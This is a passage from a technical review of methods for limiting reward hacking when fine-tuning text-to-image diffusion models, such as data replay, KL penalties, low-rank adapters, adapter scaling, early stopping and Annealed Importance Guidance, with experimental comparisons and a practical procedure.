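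In Zhu and colleagues' table, AWM, another reinforcement-learning method, reached similar text accuracy without guidance (0.97) and with it (0.96), but its ImageReward score was −0.64 without guidance and 0.96 with it. That ImageReward gap is far larger than the one between DDRL and Flow-GRPO, so a possible difference in guidance between those two seriously weakens the comparison.

No study yet seems to have compared DDRL directly with GARDO or CRD using the same prompts, guidance and target score. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists DDRL as "data anchoring" and describes data regularization as critical for preventing reward hacking in large-scale training, but its evidence is Ye and colleagues' own figures. Current evidence does not show that replay restrains reward hacking better than a well-chosen KL penalty.

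### Training fewer denoising steps

One can also restrain a model by training only part of the denoising process. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a low-rank adapter and 20 denoising steps, without replay or a KL penalty. It updates the model on only five steps at first, then on ten, fifteen and finally all twenty.

The reasoning is that early steps settle the composition and have the largest effect on the finished image, so training can gain a lot by changing a few of them. Changing every step gives the optimiser more ways to make the model's output less varied. To find good images sooner, iADD also pauses after every five steps of generation, drops unpromising candidates and branches the promising ones.

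With CLIPScore as the target, iADD scored 0.383 on prompts about animals doing human activities, close to DanceGRPO's 0.389. iADD's images for the same prompt varied slightly more, with a perceptual distance of 0.769 against 0.762. Combining iADD with GRPO raised CLIPScore to 0.413 and perceptual distance to 0.778. In a blind study, 40 raters chose iADD's images more often than DDPO's.

The much larger advantage that Neupane and colleagues report on rare prompts, 78% against DanceGRPO's 62%, is less informative than it looks, because they count an image as a success if its CLIPScore, the score being optimized, passes a threshold. An ablation better supports the main idea. At a similar reward, DDPO kept more diversity when it updated any five steps than when it updated all twenty. But the base model is old, and the tests do not show whether the schedule would still help at the high rewards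 where reward hacking begins in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Judging the generated images as a set

Replay computes its loss on noised training data, not on the images the model generates. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the worst case, a network can make predictions on noised data with arbitrarily small error at every timestep and still produce images that almost all lack some desired property. A small early mistake takes the image to a state that noised training data rarely or never reach. Errors there add little or nothing to the loss, so the network can make large mistakes from then on.

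The proof does not contradict the argument that a low diffusion loss limits the divergence between the data and the finished images. That argument requires fresh noise at every sampling step, while the proof concerns deterministic sampling, which Ye and colleagues used to evaluate their image models. The network in the proof is contrived, and real training is unlikely to find it by accident, but reward training searches for places where the reward is high and no penalty opposes it.

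An experiment by the same researchers supports this. They used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, then trained a second copy on its images with the ordinary diffusion loss. The second copy's reward levelled off well below the first's. The diffusion loss may therefore pass on only part of the desired quality, even when the training pairs have exactly that quality.

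One remedy uses the original images to build a reward. A small classifier learns to distinguish real images from the base model's, using features from a pretrained vision network. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then rewards images that the classifier scores as real. On SiT, an image generator, this lowered FID without guidance from 9.38 to 2.62. Later training on human preferences gave a better trade-off between reward and fidelity, with less oversaturation. Unlike replay, this kind of reward can penalize strange new images, but it is also a learned score that a model could hack.

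*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the KL penalty and adds a term that compares whole sets of images. In one version, an image earns a bonus for being close to the base model's images and far from the other new ones. The bonus would be smaller for a garish image unlike anything the base model makes, or for a near-copy of other new images.

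They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against the same training method with only a KL penalty. At a GenEval score of 0.95, this version produced 9% more diverse images but took 7% more time to train. A version that rewards only differences between images reached a text accuracy of 0.96 with 17% more diversity and 1% more training time. These gains over a tuned KL penalty are modest, and they were measured at much higher target scores than Ye and colleagues used to test replay on images.

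## Training only a low-rank adapter

Unlike replay and KL penalties, which add a term to the objective, a low-rank adapter limits how training can change the weights. Clark et al. and Prabhudesai et al. chose adapters to save memory, so any protection against reward hacking was a side effect. How much protection to expect depends on which weight changes a low rank rules out.

### Two thin matrices beside a frozen one

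An adapted layer computes W₀x + BAx. If the layer turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, W₀ is a d_out × d_in matrix, A is r × d_in, and B is d_out × r, where r is the rank. BA has the same shape as W₀, but A and B together contain only r(d_in + d_out) numbers.

In a layer of 1,280 by 1,280, a common size in Stable Diffusion, W₀ has 1,638,400 weights. A rank-8 adapter has 8 × (1,280 + 1,280) = 20,480, or 1.25% as many, and a rank-32 adapter has 5% as many. The share can be much smaller over a whole network. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained about 800,000 weights instead of 800 million. They estimated that tracing the reward back through all 50 denoising steps would take about a terabyte of memory. The adapter halved that, and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them reduced it to 15 gigabytes.

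B normally starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model at first. A starts with random numbers. If both started at zero, neither would change, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and store the sum as an ordinary weight matrix, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

Many implementations also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, during training, which complicates comparisons between ranks. If α stays at 64, the constant is 8 at rank 8 but 2 at rank 32, so the two runs differ in the scale of their updates as well as in rank. Some researchers use α/√r instead, because the usual constant makes gradients too small at high ranks.

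The developer also chooses which layers get an adapter. Clark and colleagues adapted the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and the feedforward layers, which process each part of the image separately. Including the feedforward layers gave slightly better results. Adapting the text encoder or the decoder did not help in their early tests, so they left both unchanged.

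### A weak pull towards the base model

Weight decay shrinks every trained number a little at each update. In full fine-tuning, this pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the base model's weights. With an adapter, the layer equals W₀ when the adapter's update is zero, so decay on A and B pulls the layer back towards W₀.

The decay of 0.1 that Clark and colleagues used was weak. At each update, decay multiplies every entry of A and B by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay. Their short runs had 2,000 updates with η = 0.0004, so decay alone would have shrunk A and B by about 8% and their product by about 15%.

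The reward can easily outweigh decay that weak. When the gradient for a parameter keeps the same sign, Adam moves the parameter by roughly η per update, however small the gradient is. Decay subtracts ηλ times the parameter's current value, so the two balance only when the parameter reaches 1/λ, which is 10. By comparison, weights in a layer of this size are typically a few hundredths. Clark and colleagues found that weight decay slightly improved results but was not critical.

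### Why a low rank might limit hacking

Jena and colleagues prove that reward training ends in a single picture, assuming that the model can represent any distribution. An adapter makes this assumption less realistic, since training can reach only models that differ from the base model by a low-rank change in each layer.

At rank 8, the adapter reduces the layer's input to the eight numbers in Ax, and its output depends only on them. The layer responds exactly as it did before along the other 1,272 directions of a 1,280-wide input. The adapter can't learn a separate, unrelated correction for each of thousands of prompts, so a hack that needs many such corrections should be harder to learn.

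Updates may also be smaller. A receives no gradient until B has moved away from zero, so the adapter changes slowly at first. Small weight changes usually change the noise predictions only slightly, so a small adapter update would act somewhat like a KL penalty, without the extra computation.

### Why it might not

An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions its weight update can span, but not how large the update can be. Multiplying B by a thousand makes the update a thousand times larger without changing its rank.

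A low rank can concentrate the damage in a few directions. Suppose two updates to a 1280 by 1280 layer have the same sum of squared entries, but one spreads its effect evenly over all 1,280 directions and the other evenly over only eight. The low-rank update is then √(1280/8), or about 12.6, times as strong along each of its eight directions. Two models equally far from the base model in weight space may therefore produce very different pictures.

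A low-rank adapter also restricts the change to each layer much more tightly than the change to the image, because the network has many adapted layers with nonlinear operations between them and the sampler runs the whole network at every denoising step. Clark and colleagues trained an adapter with gradients from only the last few steps, then switched it on for different parts of the process. The images changed substantially only when the adapter was active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps. Because every step uses the same weights, training on the last few steps had also changed the model's behaviour at much earlier ones.

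A hack can also be simple. A rank-one update adds u(v·x) to a layer's output, where u and v are fixed vectors. If v·x is about the same for every prompt, the update adds about the same vector each time. In principle, that could push every picture towards one palette or one kind of lighting.

Some of Clark and colleagues' results suggest that a style needs few directions. They trained a rank-8 adapter on HPSv2 using only the names of 45 animals as prompts, and the style it learned carried over to other subjects. This is useful if people want the style everywhere, but a larger model, trained at rank 32 on a mix of rewards, sometimes drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

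So a low rank may block intricate hacks that differ from prompt to prompt while still allowing crude ones that are the same for every prompt. It might even favour the crude ones, since the few available directions are best used for changes that raise the score for most prompts. This is speculation, but the hacks people complain about most, such as garish colour and repeated faces, are crude.

### Collapse at rank 8

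Clark and colleagues' animal pictures collapsed within 2,000 updates of four images each, with a rank-8 adapter and a weight decay of 0.1.

Deng and colleagues tested full fine-tuning with the same base model, reward and kind of prompts. It also collapsed without a KL penalty, but not with a strong one. This suggests that the penalty mattered more than the number of trainable weights, though the comparison is not controlled because the training algorithms differ.

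Rank 8 was also enough for several other kinds of hack in Clark and colleagues' experiments:

- When the reward favoured images that are hard to compress, long training covered them in fine texture and destroyed their content. One octopus had more than eight arms.
- When the reward was CLIP's estimate of how well the image matches the prompt, the score kept rising but the image quality fell after many updates.
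- When the reward was an image classifier's confidence that a picture of a mouse showed a cat, the generator kept the mouse's shape and added cat-like texture.

The classifier result is the most relevant because fooling a classifier with texture is close to what a generator does when it exploits a reward model. An adapter with about 1% of a layer's weights could learn to do this.

Prabhudesai and colleagues had the same trouble with an even smaller share of trainable weights. When they backpropagated the reward through every denoising step, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Backpropagating through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50, delayed this collapse. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, they still had to stop training at the seventh epoch, because beyond a certain score the images no longer matched their prompts.

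Jena and colleagues trained adapters on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, with PickScore or HPSv2 as the target. They report a severe loss of variety when training had no further restraint. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the PickScore-trained SDXL produced nearly the same pose and background for all six seeds, while the base model varied both. The adapted models also consistently scored below their base models on CLIP's measure of how well images match the prompt. So neither the adapter nor the use of preference rewards that take the prompt as input kept the images faithful to the prompt.

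Adding a KL penalty to the adapter helped, but the right strength depended heavily on the base model. Jena and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours on H100s, so finding the right one required a lot of compute.

This breakdown is a different problem from reward hacking. A heavier KL penalty should keep the model closer to the base model, which makes acceptable pictures. If the pictures break down instead, the optimisation has probably become unstable. The adapter evidently did not prevent that either, so a team that moves to a new base model can't assume its old penalty weight will work just because the adapter is the same.

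### The same adapter with five training methods

If a low rank limited how far the pictures could move, models with the same adapter and the same target score should end up at similar distances from the base model. An experiment by Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* is a good test of this. To compare five training methods, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 updates with each, always using a rank-32 adapter.

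The paper's own method, SERF, generates an image and computes the direction in which a small change would raise the reward most. It then adds fresh noise to the image and trains the network to match the base model's prediction, shifted in that direction. Adjoint Matching also includes a penalty for leaving the base model. DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT, has no such penalty. It follows the reward's gradient through the last denoising step, averaged over several noised copies of the image. The weight decay was 0.0001, a thousandth of the value in the original DRaFT experiments, so the adapter and the length of training were almost the only restraints in the DRaFT-LV runs.

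The table compares checkpoints with similar PickScores, averaged over three runs. Passaro and colleagues computed FID separately for each prompt, against the base model's images for that prompt, and averaged the results. Because there are so few images per prompt, the FID values are far higher than usual and are only meaningful compared with one another. Variety is the average distance between images made from the same prompt.

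| Method | PickScore (target) | CLIPScore | FID from base model | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.54 | 0.290 | – | 0.128 |
| DRaFT-LV | 23.42 | 0.274 | 221 | 0.063 |
| Adjoint Matching | 23.31 | 0.293 | 192 | 0.059 |
| VGG-Flow | 23.37 | 0.284 | 181 | 0.102 |
| RSM | 23.42 | 0.285 | 173 | 0.097 |
| SERF | 23.45 | 0.297 | 145 | 0.095 |

The distance from the base model varies by half, and between 46% and 80% of the base model's variety remains. The adapter's rank was the same throughout, so it cannot explain these differences. DRaFT-LV moved furthest from the base model and matched the prompts worst. When the target was an updated HPSv2 instead, DRaFT-LV again had the highest FID, 193 compared with SERF's 127 at almost the same target score.

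A penalty for leaving the base model did not guarantee variety, though. Adjoint Matching, which has such a penalty, produced slightly less varied images than DRaFT-LV. Among the models trained on HPSv2, those using DRaFT-LV and Adjoint Matching often made unnatural images, while those using VGG-Flow and RSM sometimes gave animals human-like faces.

Passaro and colleagues deliberately chose target scores at which hacking was not yet pronounced. After longer training, the methods might differ more or rank differently. The adapter may still have had an effect, since all five methods might have done worse with every weight trainable.

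### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained with a low-rank adapter and with full fine-tuning, using HPSv2 as the target. After 100 epochs, the score had risen from 2.74 to 3.30 with the adapter and to 3.09 with full fine-tuning, so the adapter's gain was 60% larger. These scores are ten times the usual HPSv2 values.

This counts against the idea that adapters are safer because they learn more slowly. If the adapter raises the target score faster, it may also start reward hacking in fewer epochs. However, the learning rate was 0.001, which is common for adapters but very high for full fine-tuning. If both runs used it, the full fine-tuning run may have been badly tuned.

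The ablation gives only the target score, so it doesn't show which model made better pictures. A fair test would tune the learning rate for each method and compare pictures at the same target score, over several runs. The same design would work for comparing ranks. Without such a test, there is no good basis for a claim such as "rank 8 halves reward hacking", or even for saying whether adapters reduce or increase it.

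Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *DiT-Air*, used a method similar to DRaFT in the last stage of training a text-to-image model, with HPSv2 as the reward. PickScore rose from 21.5 to 22.1, the aesthetic score from 5.89 to 6.21 and GenEval from 79.0 to 82.9. FID worsened from 22.5 to 32.2, which they attribute to a change in the kind of images the model produced. The held-out scores are encouraging, but none of these figures measures how much images vary for a single prompt. Comparing scores before and after training also cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the number of trainable weights.

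### Higher and lower ranks

Khazrak, Nejad and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning*, compared adapters of five ranks. They trained the adapters on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, using the ordinary diffusion loss and no reward, with the same learning rate and batch size for every rank.

| Rank | Trained weights | FID after 10 epochs | FID after 20 epochs |
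|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49,152 | 131.4 | – |
| 4 | 98,304 | 124.1 | 130.9 |
| 8 | 196,608 | 124.2 | 132.3 |
| 16 | 393,216 | 132.3 | 131.4 |
| 32 | 786,432 | 131.6 | – |

They conclude that ranks of 4 and 8 make the best use of a fixed training budget. The evidence for this is thin. Doubling training from 10 to 20 epochs worsened the FID of the two best ranks by 7 to 8 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst ranks after 10 epochs. The three ranks they tested at 20 epochs were within 1.5 points of one another. The differences could be mostly noise, and all the models made poor images, with FIDs above 120. A small transformer model also did best at rank 4, but its FID was above 380.

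Even a clear result would be little evidence about reward hacking, because the best rank in this experiment may be wrong for reward fine-tuning. A higher rank could improve FID here by helping the adapter fit real photographs, but in reward fine-tuning it could help the adapter fit the reward model's errors.

Khazrak and colleagues also cite a more promising idea, T-LoRA, which varies the adapter's rank with the denoising step. It comes from work on teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, where overfitting is worst at the noisiest steps. Those steps also determine much of a picture's composition, so limiting the adapter there might preserve variety in reward fine-tuning too. But overfitting to a reward is a different problem from overfitting to a few pictures, so T-LoRA would need to be tested separately for reward fine-tuning.

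### A language-model result that may not transfer

The best-known evidence for adapters as a restraint comes from language models. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Low-Rank Adaptation on the Performance, Efficiency, and Regularization of RLHF*, trained LLaMA 7B with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Their adapter had 0.2% as many weights as the model, yet the trained model outperformed a publicly released one that had been fully fine-tuned. Removing the KL penalty did not harm performance on their main test. Reinforcement learning usually made the model's answers less factual, but the adapter largely prevented this.

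Dropping the penalty may be less safe for an image model. The result comes from one length of training and one test, which used other language models in place of human judges. A longer run might have needed the penalty. Unlike text, which is made of separate tokens, an image can change by tiny amounts everywhere at once, so a generator can add faint grain or texture that raises the score. Methods such as DRaFT make this even easier, because the reward's gradient points directly to such changes.

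The gradient is only part of the explanation, however. Jie Liu and colleagues, who introduced Flow-GRPO in 2025, used reinforcement learning to train rank-32 adapters for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the lettering task. Removing the KL penalty left text accuracy almost the same, but the ImageReward score fell well below the base model's.

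## Scaling the adapter down and stopping early

A low-rank adapter does not reliably prevent reward hacking during training, but it makes the damage easier to reduce afterwards. The frozen weights still hold the base model, so one can scale the adapter down and keep only part of what it learned. One can also return to a checkpoint from before the images got worse, with or without an adapter.

### Turning the adapter down

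With an adapter scale s, each adapted layer computes W₀x + s·BAx. The scale has to apply to the product BA, because multiplying both A and B by 0.75 would shrink the update to 0.75² ≈ 0.56 of its size.

The weights move in a straight line as s changes, but the images need not. Two adapted layers in a row, with updates Δ₁ and Δ₂ and nothing between them, already give

(W₂ + sΔ₂)(W₁ + sΔ₁) = W₂W₁ + s(Δ₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁) + s²Δ₂Δ₁.

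Halving the adapter's scale s halves the middle term but cuts the last one to a quarter. The nonlinear operations in a real network and the repeated denoising steps can make the effect even less proportional to s, so an adapter at half scale could have much more or much less than half the effect.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained one adapter for aesthetic score and another for images that compress well, then averaged the two sets of weights. The aesthetic score was 5.32 with the compression adapter, 7.13 with the aesthetic adapter and 6.61 with the averaged weights, well above the midpoint of 6.23. The compressibility score was also above its midpoint, at 7.92 compared with 6.95.

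Jena and colleagues argue theoretically that scaling acts as a penalty on weight changes. If training has reached a peak of the reward, and the reward falls off quadratically from there back to the base model, then the model at scale s maximizes the reward minus a penalty of strength α for moving away from the base weights, where s = 1/(1 + α). A scale of 0.75 corresponds to α = 1/3. Under the same assumptions, scaling gives up a fraction (1 − s)² of the gain in reward. At 0.75, this is only 6%, while the squared distance from the base weights falls by 44%.

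This result looks very favorable, but it rests on a strong assumption. Many runs end while the reward is still climbing, and scaling the adapter down then loses more reward. The penalty in the proof is also unusual because it weights each change by how sharply the reward responds to it. An ordinary penalty on squared distance would mostly remove changes that do little for the reward, whereas scaling shrinks every change by the same fraction. The argument also covers only the target score and the weights, so experiments are needed to tell whether the pictures get better.

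The practical advantage of adapter scaling is clearer. A single training run gives a whole curve of strengths, and each point requires only generating and scoring some images. The weight of a KL penalty or of replay, by contrast, has to be chosen before training, and each new value needs a new run. Jena and colleagues used 256 GPU-hours to test eight strengths of the KL penalty for one base model and one reward. In a recent comparison, Passaro and colleagues also repeated the training, with other learning rates or reward strengths, to reach different target scores.

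### Trained on HPSv2, judged by PickScore

Clark and colleagues compared adapter scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and used PickScore as the held-out score. The adapters had rank 32, and training lasted 10,000 updates of 16 images each. The three restraints worked as follows:

- For adapter scaling, they multiplied the finished adapter by constants below 1.
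- For early stopping, they scored checkpoints from along the training run.
- For the KL penalty, they trained several separate models, each with a different penalty weight.

They plotted how well gains on HPSv2 carried over to PickScore under each restraint, and scaling the adapter did best. They trained their final model for twice as long on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, then scaled its "LoRA weights" by 0.75 to reduce overfitting. This could mean they scaled either the product of the adapter's two matrices or each matrix. The final model differs from their overfitted, unscaled models in its reward as well as its scale, so comparing the samples doesn't isolate the effect of scaling.

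HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from the same network, OpenCLIP-H, so some hacks may fool both. They are not interchangeable, because training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.2870, about a fifth of the rise from training on HPSv2 itself. A restraint that does well on PickScore has therefore preserved something beyond the target score, but that could still include an error the two scorers share. The comparison had no human votes or measure of variety to settle whether it does.

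The KL penalty was also weaker than it could have been, because it covered only the last denoising step. That step affects only fine detail, so nothing directly penalised changes to the earlier steps, which determine the picture's composition and content. A penalty on every step might have worked better.

Early stopping may have had a handicap too. In their long runs, Clark and colleagues kept the learning rate at full value for the first 100 updates and then lowered it, to about a third by update 1,000 and a tenth by update 10,000. Early checkpoints therefore came from a rougher stage of training than the final adapter. A run planned to end at update 1,000 would have lowered its learning rate further by then and might have produced a better model. Without such a handicap, the result is slightly surprising, because if a model learns real improvements first and hacks later, an early checkpoint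 has mostly the improvements, while a scaled adapter has a reduced amount of both.

They did not test replay, so the experiment can't tell us whether scaling an adapter works better than training on original image-text pairs.

A second comparison partly contradicts the first. Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, and plotted the target score against variety rather than against a held-out score. Adapter scaling tended to beat the KL penalty on the models trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty seemed to do better on those trained on HPSv2, which was also the target in Clark and colleagues' test. The better restraint apparently depends on the reward and on what is measured.

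Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) also provide support for scaling, though weaker, in *You Only Look One Step*. Their training method sends the reward's gradient from the finished image to one randomly chosen denoising step, skipping the steps between. They trained adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts such as "a painting of a cat", covering 45 animals. The images lost variety, most noticeably when the aesthetic predictor was the reward, and scaling the adapter down reduced the problem. The evidence is a set of sample pictures at several scales. The only scores they report for the fine-tuned models are target scores during training, so readers can't tell how much variety returned or how much reward was lost.

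### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping is easy, particularly with an adapter. A copy of Prabhudesai and colleagues' adapter takes up about 3.2 megabytes at 32-bit precision, against 3.2 gigabytes for the whole network. The developer can therefore save a hundred checkpoints and decide where to stop after the run has finished.

Deciding when to stop training is hard. Prabhudesai and colleagues always stopped at the seventh epoch for rewards such as the aesthetic score, which ignore the prompt and come from fairly small datasets.

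That number has little meaning outside their setup. Stopping there would have been far too late for their own runs with full backpropagation. In another of their comparisons, ReFL was already over-optimised after 14 updates, while DDPO had hardly changed the images in the early updates. A different learning rate or batch size would also change when to stop. A limit on the target score would probably transfer better than a limit on epochs, since it at least accounts for training speed. But two methods can reach the same score with very different pictures, as the earlier comparisons at equal target scores show.

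The target score keeps rising during reward hacking, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that other reward scores often fall while HPS-v2.1, the target, rises, which suggests stopping when those scores start to fall. But a held-out model's score may fall too late if the model shares some of the target's weaknesses, and it won't fall at all if the model shares all of them.

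If two held-out scores peak at different checkpoints, there is no formula for deciding which to trust, and somebody has to look at the images. Adapter scaling makes a range of models easy to try, but choosing a scale of 0.75 over 0.5 requires as much trust in a measure of quality as choosing one checkpoint over another.

### Blending predictions instead of weights

One can also leave both models as they are and combine their noise predictions while the image is being made. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, use this to imitate a stronger KL penalty without new training. The optimum under a KL penalty of strength β is proportional to p_base·exp(r/β). Raising it to the power λ and multiplying by p_base to the power 1 − λ gives

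p_base · exp(λr/β),

which is the optimum for a penalty of strength β/λ. A model trained at β = 2,000 can therefore stand in for one at β = 5,000 if λ = 0.4. The formula applies to finished images, whose probabilities nobody can compute, so DeRaDiff blends the two models at each denoising step instead. This is an approximation. When both models add the same amount of noise, it amounts to a weighted average of their predictions for the next, slightly cleaner image.

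Manujith and colleagues checked it on SDXL by training models at six penalty strengths and using each one to imitate those with stronger penalties. Over 15 such pairs, the average PickScore of the imitation differed from that of the retrained model by a mean of 0.00036 and a maximum of 0.0011. The scores themselves had a standard deviation of only 0.0014, so the typical error was about a quarter of the spread. The imitation is accurate enough to narrow a search for the right strength, but matching average scores doesn't prove that the two models make equally varied images.

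This also helps explain why adapter scaling works. If the adapter changes the predictions only slightly, scaling it by s changes them by roughly s times as much, which is the same as blending with λ = s. Scaling then approximates a stronger KL penalty with half the compute of blending, since only one network has to run. The more the adapter changes the model, the more the results of the two methods differ.

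A weight above 1 exaggerates what the model learned. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) uses a weighted sum of the two models' outputs both to go beyond the fine-tuned model and to balance competing goals. Manujith and colleagues found that weights above 1 eventually produced artifacts like those of reward hacking.

### Annealed Importance Guidance

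Adapter scaling and a constant blend treat all denoising steps alike. Jena and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because early steps determine which of many possible pictures will appear and later ones fill in the detail. In their toy example with two clusters of points, a very noisy point can end up in either cluster when denoised, while a nearly clean point stays in its own. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw something similar in images. When they switched their adapter off for ten steps at a time, the early steps mainly affected the content and the late ones the fine detail.

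Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG) therefore starts with the base model and gradually hands over to the fine-tuned one. The prediction at timestep t is

γ(t)·ε_base + (1 − γ(t))·ε_θ, with γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p.

Here T is the timestep of pure noise, and a larger p keeps most of the weight on the base model for longer. Jena and colleagues tried seven values of p from 1 to 5. The table shows the weight on the fine-tuned model.

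| Progress from noise to image | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To measure variety, they made 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared them with the base model's using FID, recall and a spectral distance. Recall estimates how much of the base model's range the new images cover. The spectral distance compares how widely the two sets of image features spread, ignoring any overall shift in style. For both base models and both rewards, AIG kept more variety at a given target score than adapter scaling or the KL penalty, though its lead was smaller on the models trained on HPSv2. On the PickScore-trained models, adapter scaling came close to AIG on FID but had lower recall and a larger spectral distance, especially with SDXL. Its images therefore resembled the base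 model's on average but covered less of their range.

These measures favour AIG somewhat, because they treat the base model as the ideal and the base model determines the composition in AIG. But people also preferred AIG in a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes. Voters saw nine images from AIG beside nine from the fine-tuned model without any restraint. They preferred AIG for variety and quality, and rated it about the same for matching the prompt. Giving each participant equal weight barely changed the result. No vote compared AIG with a scaled-down adapter, so it is unknown whether people can see AIG's advantage over that method.

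AIG gives the fine-tuned model nearly full control of the last steps, so hacks that consist of texture or colour can survive. The results for photo prompts suggest this. AIG matched these prompts slightly worse than adapter scaling did, because it kept more of the fine-tuned model's cartoonish style. Jena and colleagues also concede that AIG does little to improve the number or position of objects. The base model determines these early, so AIG loses much of what the fine-tuned model may have learned about them from reward training.

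The base and fine-tuned models both have to make a prediction at nearly every step, which roughly doubles the time needed to generate each image. Classifier-free guidance already needs two predictions per step, so using it with both models raises the total to four. Memory use hardly grows if the fine-tuned model is an adapter, since the same network can run with the adapter on and then off. Switching abruptly from the base model to the fine-tuned one would avoid the extra time, because only one model would run at each step. Jena and colleagues left that for future work, and *ImageReFL* later used such a switch.

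## Combining the restraints and finding what they miss

A developer can combine all three restraints by training an adapter with replay and then scaling the adapter down. Ye and colleagues combined an adapter with synthetic replay in their lettering test. No experiment has tested the whole sequence below, so its order is inferred from the separate results.

### One run, step by step

1. Measure the base model on fixed prompts and seeds: the target score, a held-out score or two, variety among images of the same prompt, and the diffusion loss on held-out captioned images. Later figures mean little without this baseline. At eight images for each of 200 prompts, it takes 1,600 images, or 1% of the 160,000 that Clark and colleagues generated in a long run. People should also look at the base images that the reward model ranks highest, since this tests the reward before training can exploit it.

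2. Choose the replay data. Real pairs suit a model that has to keep its original range of subjects and styles. Synthetic images suit a developer who can't get the original pairs, or whose pairs look worse than the base model's usual output. Each synthetic image costs a full generation, typically 50 network evaluations or 100 with guidance, and it carries over the base model's faults. Pairs with high aesthetic scores may push the model the same way as the reward, so a more varied sample is a better restraint.

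3. Set the rank. A rank of 32 is a sensible start, mainly because many recent comparisons used it. There is no good evidence that a lower rank is safer. The adapter's clear benefit is memory: for every trained weight, Adam needs a gradient and two running averages, or 12 bytes at 32-bit precision. That comes to 9.6 gigabytes for 800 million weights and 9.6 megabytes for the 800,000 in Prabhudesai and colleagues' adapter. The saving in computation is smaller, because the gradient still has to pass through the frozen layers.

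4. Set the replay weight. Published weights don't transfer, so compare the sizes of the two gradients after some reward updates. At the very start, the base model already predicts noise well on its own data, and the replay gradient is mostly random variation. Then try three weights, each ten times the last, in short runs. These trials are the main expense. Replay itself can add as little as a tenth to the network evaluations.

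5. Save checkpoints often, especially early, because some methods start hacking within a few dozen updates. An adapter takes up only megabytes, so this costs almost nothing.

6. Compare checkpoints from different runs at the same target score. Neupane and colleagues did this in both directions, measuring variety at a fixed reward of 0.38 and reward at a fixed level of variety. Testing ten checkpoints as thoroughly as the base model takes 16,000 images.

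7. Adjust the adapter scale last, on the best one or two checkpoints, and confirm the choice with a blind vote on new prompts. Any change to the rank or replay weight would mean choosing the scale again. This step needs no training. It does need a new measurement of the diffusion loss, because replay trained the adapter at full scale and not at 0.75.

The restraints may also interfere with each other. Replay and the reward both train the same adapter, which can change the model in only a few directions. At a very low rank, replay might be able to undo a hack only by also undoing part of the improvement. If the target score stalls as soon as replay is switched on, a higher rank would be worth trying.

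### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt ignored | The reward does not use the prompt, or training has collapsed | Return to an earlier checkpoint and add a reward for matching the prompt |
| One style everywhere | One change raises the score for most prompts | Lower the adapter scale, or use the base model for the early denoising steps |
| Over-saturated colour | The reward model prefers vivid colour | Test the reward on edited photos, then correct it |
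| Noise texture | Training exploits the reward model's response to tiny changes | Increase the replay weight or flatten the reward, as described below |
| Empty backgrounds | The reward checks only objects or lettering | Add a reward for the whole picture |
| Target score not rising | The penalty is too strong, the learning rate too low, or all images for a prompt score alike | Check the spread of scores first, then reduce the replay weight |

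Liang and colleagues saw several of these problems. Preference rewards led to recurring styles and colours, while GenEval alone led to simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. Adding an HPSv2.1 reward to GenEval brought back richer scenes and delayed the hacking, but the shortcuts could still take over if training ran long enough. When Zhu and colleagues added their reward-dependent KL penalty to DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement-learning method, fewer images had white backgrounds and the rewards stayed high.

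Scoring ordinary photos with the reward model before and after slightly raising their saturation is a quick test that can help to separate the causes. If the edited versions consistently score higher, the reward model gives higher scores to more vivid colour, and a stronger restraint will reduce the effect but not remove it. The same test works with faint added noise.

### Errors inside the base model's own range

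Every restraint discussed so far limits how far the model moves or the directions in which its weights can move, regardless of whether the move is an improvement. If the base model already makes both good and bad pictures, and the reward model scores the bad ones higher, training can make the model worse without producing any new kind of picture.

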